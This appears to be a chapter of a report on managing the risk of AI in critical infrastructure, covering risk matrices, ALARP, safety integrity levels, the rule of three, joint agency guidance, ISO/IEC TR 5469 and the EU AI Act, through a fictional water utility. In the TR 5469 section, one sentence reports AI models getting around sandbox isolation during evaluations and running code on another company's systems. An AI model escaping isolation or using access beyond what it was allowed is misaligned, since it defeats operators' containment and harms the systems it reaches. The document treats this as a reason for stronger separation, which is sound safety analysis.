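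Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. When the severe hazards are also the rare ones, a matrix can do worse than chance.

A grid that rates probability and severity as low below 0.5 and high above it can rank hazards in the wrong order. Suppose the probability and severity of every hazard add up to 0.75. A hazard with probability 0.6 and severity 0.15 has one high rating, so it is rated medium overall, and its risk is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. A hazard with probability 0.4 and severity 0.35 has two low ratings, so it is rated low overall, but its risk is 0.14. Every medium hazard in this set has a lower risk than every low one, so the grid gets all of these comparisons wrong, while random guessing would get about half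 of them right.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's warning on twelve infections that blood transfusions can spread. The more severe infections tended to be rarer (correlation −0.81). The matrix still put the larger risks in the higher category, but its low category included risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. Only after adding four artificial cases based on the pattern in the data did they get the reversal Cox predicted, with smaller risks rated above larger ones. They concluded that the flaw is real but had limited practical effect in this example.

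Julian Talbot, a risk consultant, also defends the method, arguing that Cox's criticisms apply to badly designed matrices and that hardly anyone uses a two-by-two grid. But experienced engineers also draw bad matrices. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, describes a review of 30 oil-industry papers that presented matrices as good practice. The review found that some red cells in these matrices contained smaller risks than yellow ones.

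A risk matrix is good enough to separate trivial hazards from serious ones and to start a discussion, but it should not be used to decide which of two serious hazards gets the money. Vatanpour and colleagues describe a better method from drinking-water plans in Alberta, Canada, where assessors score frequency and consequence numerically and multiply the scores before placing the hazard on the matrix.

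### As low as reasonably practicable

A risk matrix does not show when to stop reducing a risk. British safety law has a test for this called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Employers must keep reducing a risk until the cost, time and trouble of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The test dates from a 1949 court case about a death in a coal mine.

Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, divides risks into three zones. It treats a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as intolerable in almost all cases. It regards a yearly risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The principle that risks should be kept as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) matters most between these limits.

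Suppose a second pressure sensor would cost the utility £20,000 over ten years and cut the yearly chance of a £400,000 burst from 1 in 50 to 1 in 500. The sensor would prevent an expected £72,000 of damage over the ten years, so the utility has to fit it. A duplicate main for £5 million could prevent at most the remaining £8,000, so the utility may refuse to build one. A sensor that cost £150,000 would be a harder case, because no fixed ratio defines when a cost is "grossly" disproportionate to the benefit.

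Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* applies the three zones to the Act. Prohibited uses are intolerable, the risks of high-risk systems must be reduced as far as reasonably practicable, and most other systems are broadly acceptable. The match is imperfect because Article 9 requires designers to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible", which does not mention cost. Teichmann also notes that the Act has no numerical threshold for acceptable bias or intrusion on privacy. Without one, the utility could calculate the cost of better sensors in Southbank but not how much unfairness would justify paying for them.

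### Safety integrity levels

Engineers use a stricter approach for equipment that has to work in an emergency. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Each sets a range for how often a protective function may fail:

| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Chance of dangerous failure per hour of continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
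| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

The middle column is for functions that are needed at most once a year, such as the utility's hardwired pressure switch. Suppose the pressure rises too high once in five years, and the utility will tolerate one burst main in 2,000 years. The switch must then fail no more than once in every 400 times it is needed, which puts it in SIL 2.

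A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to one complete protective function, from the sensor to the motor it stops, rather than to a product in general. Meeting a SIL also takes more than a low enough failure rate. Software faults come from design mistakes rather than wear, so IEC 61508 also sets requirements for how engineers develop and check software. Those requirements depend on engineers being able to specify what the software should do and trace how it does it, which is difficult with a neural network.

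### How many failure-free trials are enough?

Suppose the utility wants evidence that its model fails less than once in 1,000 forecasts. If the model fails on each forecast with probability p, independently of the others, it gets n forecasts right in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

A model that failed exactly once in 1,000 times would therefore pass n trials with probability 0.999ⁿ, and a worse model would be less likely to pass. For 95% confidence that the true rate is lower, the utility needs so many trials that such a model would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

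0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the number of trials needed is about 3 ÷ p. This gives the "rule of three" its name. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the utility needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it needs about 4,700 in total.

The rule of three also guards against a trick that Gasiola and colleagues describe. A provider that has seen no failures might report a failure probability of zero, which gives it a reason to collect as little data as possible. Under the rule, 30 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 10%.

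Testing alone is impractical for the higher safety integrity levels (SILs) in IEC 61508. Even at SIL 1, the lowest level, a function in continuous use would need 300,000 hours (34 years) of testing without a dangerous failure. At SIL 4, it would need at least 34,000 years. Testers can run many copies at once, but engineers also rely on simple designs and independent backups.

The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent, resemble real use and all test the same system. Suppose the utility collects 3,000 forecasts in a row without a failure in spring. At one every 15 minutes, they cover only 31 days, and a single spell of mild weather may have affected hundreds of them, so they count as far fewer than 3,000 independent trials. They also include no day above 30°C, so they provide no direct evidence about a heatwave. Inputs can also change gradually, for example as new housing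 alters when people use water. The failure rate can then rise above the limit after the system has passed its test.

Each update to the model resets the count of trials to zero. If the supplier updates the model every month and the utility counts one independent trial a day, no version accumulates more than about 30 trials. The utility may reuse some of the old evidence if it can show that the update left the relevant behaviour unchanged, but showing this requires separate tests.

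### Recent attempts to quantify AI risk

A risk estimate needs the consequences of each failure as well as the failure rate. In December 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, published nine quantitative models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each model splits an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Human experts, and language models simulating experts, based their estimates on AI systems' scores in hacking tests. A simulation then combined the estimates into a range of results. SaferAI found that AI made attacks more effective overall, though the way it did so varied across the nine attack models.

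As an invented example, suppose 20 groups each attack water utilities four times a year, succeed 1% of the time and cause £500,000 of damage per success. Multiplying these four estimates gives an expected loss of £400,000 a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 25 and the success rate to 2%, the expected loss rises to £1 million. But errors in the estimates also multiply. If each of the four could be three times too high or too low, the result could be as much as 81 times too high or too low.

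Gasiola and colleagues propose a broader calculation for the AI Act but do not apply it to a real system. The calculation weighs a system's expected risk against the benefits of its purpose, then compares the expected reduction in risk from regulation with the cost of regulating. Because the result depends on how the assessor defines and measures probability, they recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability.

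Providers would be more honest if they reported a range instead of a single figure, but they have little commercial reason to do so. A provider that reported "between one injury in 500 years and one in 40,000" would look less competent than a rival that reported one in 10,000 years, even if both had the same evidence.

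## Putting AI into plants, grids and other control systems

An operator that has estimated the risk of an AI system still has to decide where in the plant to install it and what should happen when it fails. On 3 December 2025, nine agencies, including CISA, from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States gave joint advice on these decisions in a guide to AI in operational technology. The guide covers machine learning, large language models and AI agents, which take actions as well as produce answers. Operators can also apply the advice to the simpler statistical models and fixed control logic that engineers have used for many years.

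The guide has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including how it can fail in a plant, and train staff to work with it.
2. Consider whether AI suits the task, and what it would mean for the plant's data, suppliers and older equipment.
3. Establish governance, and test the system before and after it goes live.
4. Build in oversight and failsafe mechanisms.

What the agencies add to NIST's general framework is mostly engineering.

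### Which AI suits which part of a plant

Engineers often describe a plant's computers with the Purdue model, which sorts them into levels from the machinery up to head office.

| Purdue level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves and motors | Readings that engineers use to train predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Small computers that each control a machine or process | A lightweight, pre-trained model that detects anomalies or balances loads |
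| 2: local supervision | Screens and software for watching one process | A model that spots early signs of equipment trouble and alerts operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems for the whole site, including its store of past readings | Maintenance predictions and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office systems | Language models and agents that improve workflows, and joint analysis of plant and office data |

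Predictive models typically run on levels 0 to 3 and large language models on levels 4 and 5, where they sometimes use data exported from the plant. The split makes sense because a wrong output at level 1 can move a valve immediately, while an error in an office report usually has to get past several people before it affects the plant.

The water utility's forecasting model belongs at level 3 because it advises operators on the whole network. The chat assistant that explains the forecasts belongs at level 4, where it can read a copy of the data but cannot send commands to the pumps. The controller that burst the main in January was at level 1 and ran the motor without a person checking its commands.

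The levels are less helpful when equipment depends on the internet. Some manufacturers now build AI into control devices, and some of these devices need an internet connection to work. Such a pump controller would appear at level 1 on a diagram even though it relies on a computer outside the plant. The agencies advise operators to ask whether the AI can run on site and to insist on being able to switch it off.

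### Ten risks, and the advice on language models

The agencies list ten risks of AI in operational technology. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to the imaginary utility.

| Risk | What it could look like at the utility |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | An intruder alters the model's data to get around a safety limit |
| Data quality | Southbank's few sensors give a poor picture of demand |
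| Model drift | A new housing estate changes evening demand and the forecasts slowly get worse |
| Lack of explainability | Engineers cannot find out why the model let the reserve tank run low |
| Operator overload | False alarms distract the control room or stop pumps unnecessarily |
| Regulatory compliance | A regulator asks for an audit trail that the utility cannot produce |
| Dependency on AI | Operators forget how to run the pumps manually |
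| Interoperability | An old controller uses a data format the model cannot read |
| Complexity | Every new connection is another possible cause of a fault |
| Reliability | The chat assistant invents a plausible sensor reading |

The list has no probabilities or severities, so the utility has to rank the risks itself. It should also look for risks that make each other worse. Operators who have learned to ignore false alarms and have forgotten how to run the pumps are in much more trouble than operators with only one of those problems.

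The agencies' strongest advice is about reliability. Because language models can confabulate, the agencies conclude that these models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology.

Language models have improved a great deal since December 2025, but better average performance isn't enough to make that month's advice out of date, because a safety function has to work in rare emergencies. By the rule of three, a supplier would need about 3,000 failure-free trials of every version to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Engineers also usually build some randomness into a language model's output, so the same alarm could produce different recommendations on two nights. Removing the randomness would make the recommendations more repeatable but wouldn't make them more likely to be correct.

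The advice is harder to apply when a language model only informs the decision. Suppose the utility's assistant summarises forty alarms and leaves out the one about a pressurised main. The operator reads the summary and keeps the pump running. The operator formally made the safety decision, but the summary largely determined it. The utility should therefore keep the original alarms on the screen and treat the summary as part of the safety decision.

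### The generator example

The agencies illustrate the second principle with a fictional organisation that wants AI to predict failures of an industrial generator. Breakdowns and maintenance cost the organisation too much, and it wants 30 days' warning of a possible failure. To train and run the model, it needs past sensor readings, maintenance records and enough computing power to process large amounts of data almost in real time.

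The organisation also sets safety and security requirements. It must protect the data in storage and in transit, and log every access or change. Data collection must not push network use above 80% of bandwidth. False alarms must be rare, and each alarm must give operators enough context to act.

The project counts as a success if it achieves three things:

- 25% less downtime
- 15% lower maintenance costs
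- a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness, a measure that combines availability, speed and quality.

The bandwidth limit is a good detail, because a model that overloads the network can delay control signals even if its predictions are perfect. The treatment of errors is weaker. The only risk in the assessment is replacing equipment too early, although a missed failure could do far more damage. "Rare" also needs a number, or the supplier and the operators will each choose their own.

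The downtime target would be hard to check at a single plant. If generators there failed at random, four times a year on average, and each failure lasted equally long, the plant would have three or fewer failures in 43% of years even without AI, meeting the 25% target by luck. A fairer test would be to run the model in the background and count the failures it caught that the existing maintenance schedule missed.

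### Why most alarms can be false

The agencies tell operators to compare a system's false alarms with the base rate of real problems, because most alarms can be false even when the model seems accurate.

Suppose a company monitors 1,000 machines, of which 1% are about to fail. Its model detects 90% of these and raises a false alarm for 5% of the healthy machines:

| | About to fail | Healthy | Total |
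|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | 49.5 | 58.5 |
| No alarm | 1 | 940.5 | 941.5 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 58.5 alarms are real, or about 15%. The general formula is:

Share of alarms that are real = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of machines about to fail, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. When failures are rare, f matters far more than d, so a brochure that gives only the detection rate leaves out the more useful figure. Raising detection from 90% to 100% would increase the share of alarms that are real only to 17%, while cutting false alarms from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 65%.

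Whether 15% is good enough depends on what the company does after an alarm. If an inspection costs £500 and a breakdown costs £50,000, checking all the alarms costs about £29,000 and could prevent £450,000 of damage, so the model is well worth having. But if every alarm shuts down a machine at a cost of £10,000, the shutdowns cost £585,000, which is more than the damage they could prevent.

An operator who finds that five out of six alarms are false will also be tempted to ignore some. If operators ignore half of the alarms at random, the company catches only 45% of the failures, fewer than the supplier's tests would suggest. Frequent checks make the problem worse by producing more false alarms. If the model checked each machine daily and its errors were independent, a healthy machine would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days.

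A second check helps if it is independent. If a technician's vibration test had the same error rates as the model, and the company acted only when both indicated a fault, 77% of its alarms would be real. But the company would miss an average of 1.9 of the ten failing machines instead of one. Two models that read the same broken sensor would protect much less, because they would tend to be wrong together.

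### Keeping an AI fault away from the equipment

An AI system outside the control network needs data from inside it, but a permanent connection into the network would also give an intruder a way in. The agencies prefer a push arrangement, in which a computer in the plant sends out only the readings the AI needs. For data going to a business network, they recommend one-way transfers through a staging area that staff can audit. Someone who took over the forecasting company's servers could still corrupt the utility's forecasts but could not log in to a pump.

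This protection is incomplete if the AI's output returns to the plant automatically. The utility would then need to check every incoming value, since a false forecast could change pump speeds without anyone logging in. The outgoing data also need protection, because pressure and flow readings can reveal what a plant is doing, and a model trained on them may retain traces of them long after they are no longer needed to run the plant.

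**Testing away from the live plant.** The agencies recommend starting on equipment reserved for tests. Simple simulations let engineers find and fix problems quickly. Later tests use more realistic equipment, such as a real controller connected to simulated pumps. The system moves to the live plant for further testing only after these tests.

According to *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' identical edition of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, engineers can use simulation to introduce combinations of faults that would be too dangerous or expensive to create in reality. The utility could freeze two sensors during a simulated heatwave, which would be unsafe to try on a real town. But the engineers must first check the simulator against reality. If the simulated tank empties more slowly than the real one, the system may pass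 the test only because the simulator is wrong.

**Safe operating bounds.** A conventional program can keep the AI's outputs within a safe range. If the model recommends a pump speed of 110% and the limit is 90%, the pump runs at 90%. The range has to be wide enough for the model to be useful. If it is very narrow, the model will mostly reproduce the limits, and the utility could save money by using the limits alone.

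Fixed limits are often inadequate for equipment that responds slowly. Suppose a reserve tank loses 2% of its capacity every minute and its backup pump takes ten minutes to start. A control that reacts when the tank is nearly empty acts too late. It has to start the pump while the tank is still at least 20% full, plus a margin for error.

Engineers can also monitor the model's inputs for conditions missing from its training data. Simple limits on individual inputs may not detect unusual combinations. For example, the forecasting model's training data may include hot days and public holidays but no hot public holidays. The model's stated confidence is also an unreliable warning, because it can be high when the model is wrong.

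The agencies advise operators to set thresholds at which a plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. The utility could return to its old pumping timetable if the forecast error exceeded 10% for three days, or immediately if the weather feed stopped.

TR 5469 includes switching off the power as a possible backup action. This makes sense for a factory press, but much less for a water supply or a hospital generator, where stopping can cause harm. A water utility needs a backup that keeps water flowing, and its staff need instructions for bypassing the AI.

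**Logging.** The agencies want operators to record the AI's inputs, outputs and timestamps under a separate identity from people and other machines. If a pump setting changed at 2:14 a.m., investigators could then tell whether a person, a conventional controller or the AI had changed it. They would also have the sensor readings the model used, which they would need to reproduce the error.

**Human approval.** If an AI system only makes recommendations, they can go through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. The agencies advise operators to limit AI's direct control of equipment unless a person is involved. Where AI updates control logic, they suggest that safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state trigger a human check.

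### When human oversight is difficult

Some decisions have to be made too quickly for a person to approve them. A battery that stabilises a power grid may have to respond within a second, and the agencies warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. People can still set limits in advance, test the controller and disconnect it. But they are then overseeing the system's design rather than each decision, and an operator shouldn't describe this as human approval. It is adequate only if conventional protection can keep the system safe until a person reacts.

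In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to gradually displace human labour in critical infrastructure and leave people fewer opportunities to intervene. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and acquired security problems they still struggle with. The comparison is a good reason to design manual controls before removing the staff who would use them, though it doesn't show that AI will follow the same course.

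Repetition can also weaken oversight of slow decisions. The forecasting model makes 96 recommendations a day. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, an operator sees a dangerous one about every ten days. After a few months, clicking "accept" may become a habit. The utility could test this by inserting bad recommendations into simulator sessions and counting how many the operators reject.

Lost manual skills are a harder problem, because a fallback to manual control works only if someone can still operate the plant. Operators get less practice as the AI improves, and the faults left for them to handle may be the most difficult ones. The agencies recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as temperature, vibration or their own senses, and to know what to do when it is wrong. They don't say how often staff should practise. Running the pumps manually for one shift a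 month would use slightly more electricity, but it would show whether the fallback still worked.

An unnoticed update can undermine oversight even if operators are skilled and attentive. Keirsten Brager described the problem in *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a September 2026 article from the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber. A utility may have a good procedure for approving changes, but no one submits the change for approval when a supplier switches on a new feature, an employee connects a new data source or a model update alters the recommendations on the screen.

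The security standard CIP-010 requires North American grid operators to compare their systems with an approved baseline configuration. Brager points out that a supplier can change a model's behaviour without changing anything in that baseline. She recommends starting with an inventory of AI tools, their connections and their effects on people's work, since a utility cannot assign an owner to a tool it does not know about or decide what should trigger a review of it.

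A utility could also catch some updates by running the same 200 past days of data through the model every night and alerting an engineer if the recommendations changed. This would work even if the supplier announced nothing, but it would miss changes that affected only conditions outside those 200 days. None of the incidents in Brager's article happened at a utility, so an unnoticed update is a plausible but undocumented cause of failure there.

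### Results from cooling systems

Operators of power and water systems rarely publish measured results from AI that controls their equipment. The better-known results come from cooling systems, where the controls are similar but failures usually affect the public less.

In 2018, Google DeepMind described an AI system that controlled the cooling in several of Google's data centres. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible settings and chose those that would save energy within safety limits. The local control system checked each instruction again before carrying it out. Operators could take over at any time, and the cooling could return to conventional rules. Google DeepMind reported that energy savings rose from roughly 12 to 30% over the first months as the system gathered more data.

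Google DeepMind later worked with Trane, a maker of building controls, on live experiments at two commercial sites, and reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% in 2022. The two projects show that AI can improve physical control while conventional limits remain in place, and that savings vary widely from site to site. These figures measure energy rather than safety, so a water utility would also want to know how often the limits overrode the AI, how often operators took over and what happened when they did.

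### How functional safety standards treat AI

Conventional limits are especially important because the established functional safety standards do not specify how to approve AI, and some prohibit it. TR 5469, which ISO and IEC published in January 2024, is meant to fill part of this gap. It classifies AI by how it is used and by how well engineers can assure it.

| Usage level | How the AI is used | Example at the utility |
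|---|---|---|
| A1 | In a safety-related system, with automatic decisions | AI decides when to cut the pump motor |
| A2 | In a safety-related system, without automatic decisions | AI checks the pressure switch for signs of wear |
| B1 | Only to develop a safety-related system, where the resulting function can make automatic decisions | AI helps to write the program that cuts the motor |
| B2 | Only to develop a safety-related system, where the resulting function cannot make automatic decisions | AI helps to write a program that displays the switch's condition |
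| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | Pump recommendations change how often the pressure gets too high |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated well enough to have no effect | The billing department's chatbot |

The other scale has three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as more testing and monitoring. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. One system can include several classes. For example, the ordinary software libraries beneath a neural network may be in Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be in Class II or III.

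Class III technology has no accepted route to approval at levels A1 to C. At level D, engineers can apply existing safety principles to AI of any class, because the AI cannot affect the safety function. Level D is also the only level where the scheme allows a model to keep learning during operation. At the other levels, training has to finish during development, so that engineers approve the same model the plant will use.

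Level C is easy to overlook. The SIL 2 requirement for the utility's pressure switch was based on the pressure rising too high once every five years. If the forecasting model caused this to happen every year, the switch could be allowed to fail at most once in 2,000 uses, which would require SIL 3. The utility would need a more reliable switch even though nobody had changed the existing one or connected AI to it.

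Level D depends on the separation working. TR 5469 gives the example of a "sandbox", an isolated environment for running software. But Brager reports that during cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, OpenAI's models got around isolation controls and ran code on the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A demand forecaster lacks those abilities, but for a capable agent, the utility would be safer with a physically separate system than with a software barrier alone.

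*Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article from the German occupational safety and standardisation commission KAN, criticised the draft scheme for ignoring the actual risk from the whole system. The criticism is fair if anyone uses the classification by itself. AI that stops a small conveyor belt and AI that shuts down a chemical reactor could both be level A1, so an engineer also needs a risk assessment to determine how dependable each function must be.

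ISO and IEC are developing the TS 22440 series to succeed TR 5469, which provides information but no requirements. Part 1 of the new series will contain requirements. According to the British standards body BSI, the series is needed because existing general standards on functional safety don't fully cover AI, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project notice, describes Part 1 as a document to use alongside existing functional safety standards.

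ISO and IEC registered Part 1 of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* as a project in May 2024. Part 3, which will provide examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. Carmakers already have a separate ISO document on AI safety in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024).

Until the new series is ready, the utility can most easily justify a design that keeps the AI outside a conventional safety function. The hardwired pressure switch is such a function, and the utility can assess it under established standards.

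### NIST's planned profile for critical infrastructure

On 7 April 2026, NIST proposed a critical infrastructure profile that it hopes will give operators more specific guidance. The profile, described in *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), would help operators choose risk management practices and state their requirements clearly to developers and suppliers. It would account for old equipment, widely scattered sites and limited staff and money, and would try to reconcile terms that AI specialists and plant engineers use differently.

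Sheh and Stanley identify four strict requirements that the profile should address:

- Deterministic behaviour: the same input produces the same output.
- Explainability: people can understand how the system reached its output.
- Graceful degradation: performance falls gradually and visibly under difficult conditions.
- Fail-safe operation: a failure leaves the equipment in a safe state.

Determinism is useful for testing because it lets engineers reproduce a fault. But it is a weak guarantee of safety, because a deterministic model can make the same dangerous recommendation every time a sensor freezes. Graceful degradation and fail-safe operation would do more to protect the utility's customers.

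The concept note is more open to autonomous AI than the joint guide. Its examples include agents that respond to cyberattacks, robots with redundant safety systems, and optimisation systems that alert people as conditions worsen. Each example comes with a safeguard, but the note doesn't specify how much testing an agent needs or when it may act without approval. Those details would determine whether the profile gives operators more help than the general framework does.

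NIST has invited operators, suppliers and others to join a community of interest and asked them for examples of AI use, governance problems and gaps in existing guidance. It appears not to have published a draft of the profile. Its December draft covers only the general framework, so NIST may have to adapt the profile to a framework that is still changing.

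## Who is responsible for which risk in critical infrastructure

A water utility's forecasting model may come from a software company, run on a cloud provider's servers and appear on a screen that an equipment vendor built. If a bad forecast empties the reserve tank, each company can blame another. Governments seldom run the equipment. In the United States, private companies make up 80% of critical infrastructure owners and operators, according to OpenMined's *Moving fast doesn't have to break things*. Governments therefore mostly assign duties to others, through voluntary lists of roles or law.

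### The US framework of November 2024

On 14 November 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published a framework that divided the work among five groups, which Akin Gump's *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) lists:

- Cloud and computing providers secure their data centres, vet their own suppliers and watch for suspicious activity.
- AI developers design models securely and test them for dangerous abilities, bias and ways of failing.
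- Infrastructure owners and operators protect their systems, tell the public how they use AI and report its performance back to developers.
- Civil society, including universities and consumer groups, contributes research and helps to write standards.
- Governments support standards and protect the public.

The list has no separate role for equipment vendors. A pump manufacturer that buys a model and builds it into a controller is partly a developer and partly a customer, and could reasonably assume that someone else was testing the model.

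The framework was voluntary and built on President Biden's executive order on AI, as the law blog Alston Privacy explained. DHS planned to keep updating it, according to WaterISAC's *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI* (2024). Two months later, President Trump rescinded the order, and DHS ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including the AI Safety and Security Board that had prompted the framework. DHS appears never to have updated the framework. Operators can still use the list as a starting point for contracts, but it gives them no way to make developers meet their responsibilities.

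### When EU law treats infrastructure AI as high-risk

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties for only some AI systems. Point 2 of its Annex III covers AI intended as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Point 2 does not cover banks or hospitals, but other parts of the Act cover some of the AI they use, such as in credit scoring and medical devices.

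Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), rewrote the definition of a safety component in July. A component now qualifies in either of two ways:

- Its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property.

The regulation excludes AI that serves only non-safety purposes, such as efficiency or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The regulation can therefore cover systems that seem unrelated to safety. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* makes this point about the Commission's reading of the older definition.

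For infrastructure, however, the European Commission proposed a narrower test two months before the new definition became law, in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). To meet this test, the AI must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for example by detecting danger, preventing harm or triggering a safe stop. Assessors should also consider whether a backup would prevent the harm. Having a person make the final decision does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category.

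Applied to four tools at the utility, the draft gives these results:

| Tool | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecaster | Not high-risk | It improves efficiency, and other equipment handles safety |
| Alarm-ranking tool | Unclear | The Commission's examples point both ways |
| Pump controller | Probably high-risk | It controls equipment that can burst a main |
| Tool used only for cybersecurity | Not high-risk | The Act's recitals exclude such tools |

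The Commission gives the example of a model that forecasts imbalances on a power grid every 15 minutes. It accepts that a fault could affect grid stability and the electricity supply, but says the model is not high-risk because it has no direct link to the harm. That is hard to reconcile with the July definition, which depends on whether a failure endangers people and does not mention a direct link. A supplier would also struggle to argue that a failure endangers nobody if it had calculated how often a bad forecast would injure a dialysis patient.

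The draft treats a tool as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions such as those on grid stability or shutdowns. It excludes a tool that warns the control room of a coming outage as one precaution among several. The best way to classify an alarm-ranking tool is by what happens when it is wrong. If operators still see every alarm, a bad ranking delays them a little. If the tool can hide alarms, as the chat assistant's summary did, the utility should treat it as high-risk.

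The draft's closest example to the pump controller is a system that adjusts traffic lights, which the Commission considers high-risk. The supplier could fairly argue that the hardwired pressure switch would prevent a burst anyway, but the switch would not help people who need water if the controller wrongly stopped the pumps.

The **cybersecurity tool** is outside point 2 if it only watches the network for intruders. It is harder to classify if it can disconnect a pump controller whenever it suspects an attack, since a false alarm could interrupt the water supply. The utility would be wise to assess that function as it would any other automatic control.

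The Commission adds a second condition: a member state must have identified the operator as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same pump controller could therefore be high-risk in one town and not in the next. The supplier may not know which operators are critical entities, because operators can keep their status confidential. The Commission responds that suppliers can choose to meet the high-risk requirements for all customers, and that buyers can demand compliance in their contracts without giving a reason. A large grid company could easily make that demand, but a small water company may have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

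The European Commission (2026) acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission appears not to have adopted a final version of them.

### What the provider and the deployer must do

If the pump controller is high-risk, the Act divides the main duties like this:

| Task | Provider (the supplier) | Deployer (the utility) |
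|---|---|---|
| Risk | Manages risk throughout the system's life | Follows the instructions and monitors the system in use |
| Data | Checks the data for training and testing | Checks that the input data it controls suit the purpose |
| Oversight | Designs the system so that people can supervise it | Assigns trained people with the authority to intervene |
| Records | Writes the technical file and builds in logging | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
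| Faults | Corrects the system and reports serious incidents | Stops using a dangerous system and tells the provider and the authorities |

For this category, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment, with no outside body involved, and registers the system with a national authority rather than in the public EU database. Outsiders therefore have little chance of spotting a weak assessment before something goes wrong.

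A provider must report a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning about it. But most disruptions are reversible. If the controller cut off Southbank for three days without injuring anyone or damaging property, the supplier might not have to report the incident under the Act.

Public bodies and private companies that deliver public services normally have to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they use high-risk AI. Article 27 exempts the infrastructure category, and the July regulation kept that exemption when it amended other parts of the article. The AI system's provider must still consider fundamental rights when it manages risk, but it sells to 200 towns and has probably never heard of Southbank. The exemption removes the duty from the utility, which is best placed to notice the unequal service because it knows which district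 has old pipes and few sensors.

Roles can also change after the sale. For example, the utility might connect the forecaster directly to the pumps, so that the forecasts control the pumps instead of only serving as advice. If this makes the system high-risk, the utility becomes its provider and takes on all the duties in the middle column of the table. The European Parliament and Council now require the original supplier to help by providing documentation, disclosing known failure modes and giving access for testing. But the supplier is exempt from this duty if it clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. Most suppliers will presumably include this in their contracts, so the utility should ask for the documents before it signs.

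The table does not list cloud providers and model developers separately. A company that supplies a model, tool or service for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access it will give. Developers of the most capable models have additional duties. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how they should divide risk oversight, ownership, support and assurance among their staff.

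### When the duties start

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July regulation postponed these rules because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. For machinery, the Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The duties of a vendor that builds AI into a machine will therefore come mainly from machinery law.

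The grace period may matter more than the delay. If a supplier lawfully sells one unit of a pump controller before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A private utility could therefore buy a 2027 design in 2035. The rule spares suppliers from recertifying products that already work, but it also gives them a reason to avoid significant improvements.

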